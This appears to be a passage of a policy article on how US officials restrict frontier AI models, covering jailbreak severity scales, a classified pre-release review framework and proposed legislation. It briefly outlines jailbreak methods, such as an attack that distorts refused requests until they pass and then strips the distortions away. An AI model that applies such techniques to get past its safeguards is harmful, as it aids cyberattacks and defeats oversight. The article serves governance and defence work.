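Officials would need detailed evidence to apply this standard. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that evaluators identify the bottleneck a model removes and measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. They should also report what people still have to do themselves and whether defenders gain from the same ability. For example, a model removes a bottleneck if it takes an hour to find an unknown flaw in banking software that experts would need a month to find, but not if it writes convincing scam emails for a gang that already has fluent writers.

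Choosing the baseline is harder. If Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 can do the same dangerous thing, each company can cite the other's model to argue against a restriction, and the government will restrict neither. Yet it could restrict both, because both companies host their models. An open-weight model makes a better baseline because nobody can withdraw it. So in Anthropic's June tests, the results from Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, should count for more than those from GPT-5.5.

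The best argument for the capability standard is that, in Hoefer's words, "you can't un-export a capability". Proving that a model adds something new takes time, and by then users may have collected working exploits or trained another model on its answers. A government trying to prevent irreversible harm may reasonably act before it has that proof.

This argument is strongest for published weights. Waiting a day to restrict a hosted model adds risk only through the answers users get that day, though even one answer could be disastrous if it contained a pathogen design.

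The capability standard could also cover many models, because nearly every leading model can do something officials might call sensitive. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards it anyway because it is easier to administer. It requires testing only one model, whereas the incremental-risk standard requires up-to-date knowledge of every alternative, including foreign ones. CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation centre, already tests leading models, but the government has not published a rule that links its findings to particular restrictions.

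Officials could use both standards in turn. A dangerous ability might justify a stop of a few days, and only evidence of added risk would justify a longer one.

It is unclear which standard Lutnick applied. An official seemed to be describing added risk when telling Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. But the government never published the comparison, so nobody could check it.

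### The jailbreak severity scale

The existence of a jailbreak can't be the test for restricting a model, because skilled testers nearly always find one. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes how quickly the balance between testers and defences changed. In January, Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of testing its defences had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different requests.

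In February the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack. It starts with requests that a model refuses and adds random distortions until some get through. The attacker then gradually removes the distortions while trying to keep the score, the share of requests that get through, high. By April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours in a single exchange and within days in longer tasks.

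When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks or targets the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
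- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

In July Anthropic published a draft with five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Evaluators add up the scores for the four criteria to get a level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Evaluators can later raise a level but can't lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

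A jailbreak's severity score depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero now because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

Amazon's technique would score very differently on the scale depending on which side was right. If Anthropic's tests were right and even its small Haiku model could produce the same results, the capability gain was zero and the technique was CJS-0, although almost anybody could type "fix this code". If officials were right that the technique unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, it would score near the top for capability gain and probably highly for ease of use. The scale would have shown that the two sides mainly disagreed about capability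 gain. That wouldn't have settled the dispute, but an independent laboratory could test which side was right.

The scale also favors the incremental-risk standard over the other, because Anthropic made it stop at zero capability gain. An official who thinks a dangerous ability is enough to justify a restriction has no reason to accept that a jailbreak is harmless because a competitor's model is just as dangerous.

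CNAS proposed a rival scale four days before Anthropic did. Like Anthropic's, it considers how many requests a jailbreak works for, how dangerous the results are and how widely the method could spread. Its fourth criterion, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task an AI agent performs by itself. The bigger difference is that CAISI and the NSA, not the developer, would reproduce and judge the attack. They would then choose a proportionate response, from a patch to identity checks to a public shutdown. Anthropic's draft does not say which level on its scale should lead the government to act.

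The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, has since taken up the idea. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria. The system is still a proposal, and no official has to follow it.

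Outside researchers can now at least challenge Anthropic's view of its own safeguards. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, anyone can report a hacking-related jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other companies about it. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

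### The executive order and its unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers.

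Under the framework, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before its release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the framework should also set rules for confidentiality and security, and name the "trusted partners" who receive early access. The order makes the tests and threshold classified, but not the framework.

The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies under the framework, which the White House has kept private. According to Forlini (2026), the White House reviewed the draft with several technology companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The public still doesn't know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are.

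Developers do not formally need permission to release a model. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), says the order still builds "significant institutional architecture" for reviewing models before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

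The June shutdown makes that description easier to believe. A developer that declines the review now knows that BIS can send it a letter. Taking part doesn't protect a developer either. Both the US and UK governments had examined Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe. A company with a formal licence could at least show it to a judge, but under this system it has only the government's goodwill and can't tell its customers how close its next model is to the threshold.

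There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and an enemy could learn which attacks worry the NSA. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* accepts that technical details may have to stay secret, but argues that the criteria for restricting a company should be public. For instance, officials could publish the rule that a model needs extra safeguards if it can break into a well-defended network unaided, without revealing which network they use to test it.

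### Proposals for a law

The Atlantic Council also wants Congress to divide the work between agencies. CAISI would evaluate models, and BIS could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. CAISI has the evaluators but cannot restrict models, while BIS has that power but does little evaluation. The Atlantic Council adds that the thresholds for review should not depend on information companies volunteer, because companies would then stop volunteering it.

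One proposal for emergencies would have officials produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to four congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Companies could appeal.

The time limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days. The required finding would have mattered much more, because nobody has publicly shown that Fable 5 caused broad harm in its three days on sale, and Lutnick's aim was to prevent future harm rather than stop harm already under way. Read literally, the proposal would forbid purely preventive orders, the power that supporters of the capability standard most want to keep.

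Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the government to have a legal power to block models shortly before it used such a power against his company. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

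Anthropic's bill would make the power much harder to use. On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's October report, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and neither has become law.

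Going to court first need not be slow, because federal judges can issue a temporary order within hours, and in urgent cases without hearing the other side. The word "imminent" is the more serious obstacle, because a model that could help a group develop a pathogen over two years might pose a catastrophic danger that isn't imminent. In June the government would have had to explain to a judge why an exploit that Haiku 4.5 could reproduce threatened a catastrophe, and it might well have lost.

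The law firm Pillsbury mentions a bipartisan discussion draft from June that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) called for government-set hazard levels, much like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would require particular safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. This is a capability standard because a model's level would depend on what it can do rather than on what competitors sell. A model at a high level would need stronger safeguards but would not automatically be shut down, which partly answers the objection that the standard covers too many models.

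The largest developers are planning to set standards themselves. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modelled on the US regulator of brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies want to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The brokers' regulator, by contrast, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a broker it punishes can appeal to the commission and then to a federal court.

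### What foreign customers may conclude

An order that officials can lift in a day is also easier for them to impose, since a mistake seems likely to interrupt service for only a few days. Foreign customers may see it differently, because they can lose service in an evening and have no vote in the country that imposed the order.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) collects reactions from abroad. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it marketed as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's open Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, also urged customers around the world to use open-weight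 models so they could control their own fate.

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the three releases as responses to the ban. Sakana's advertising plainly was one, but training a model takes time, so Z.ai and Rio must have started well before 12 June. The same caution applies to their figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open models grew there from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth came before the shutdown, and low prices probably explain a lot of it. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also have national models built on Qwen, but their developers chose it in 2025.

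European officials had already complained about depending on Washington. CEPA concludes that the United States has shown it can use access to AI as a foreign policy tool, with immediate worldwide effect and no meaningful recourse. CEPA also expects Chinese models with fewer safeguards to match Fable 5 within months. These are reasons for European governments to look for alternatives, but CEPA gives no example of a European government that has left an American provider.

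Leaving American AI providers would only partly protect foreign customers from US restrictions. If a Thai bank runs GLM-5.2 on its own computers, Washington can't cut off its access to the model with a letter. But the bank still needs chips, and the advanced American ones now require a licence. It would also have to accept a weaker model. For many customers, it is cheaper to keep an American provider and have an open model ready as a backup.

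Supporters of a legal process reply that clear rules would reassure customers more than an undefined power. Anthropic argues that cyber defenders and others need certainty about their access, and wants the rules to apply equally to all leading developers. The argument is convincing as far as planning goes. An 18-day shutdown once every five years would leave a customer without the model about 1 per cent of the time, which most businesses could survive. Businesses can plan for a shutdown much more easily if they know what triggers an order, how much notice they will get and when the order must end.

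Most of the proposed protections are for American companies and Congress. For example, a written finding sent to a Senate committee doesn't help a hospital in Lyon, which may never see it. The Atlantic Council also concedes that a statute can't stop a future administration from acting differently, although it would give courts a clear standard to enforce.

Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They point out that China already requires a security assessment before a public launch, and that more than 700 models had completed the official filing by the end of 2025 without halting the industry. Foreign customers have some reason to prefer this approach, because when a safety rule applies to everyone, American hospitals and banks lose a model at the same time as foreign ones, and officials must answer to voters for switching it off.
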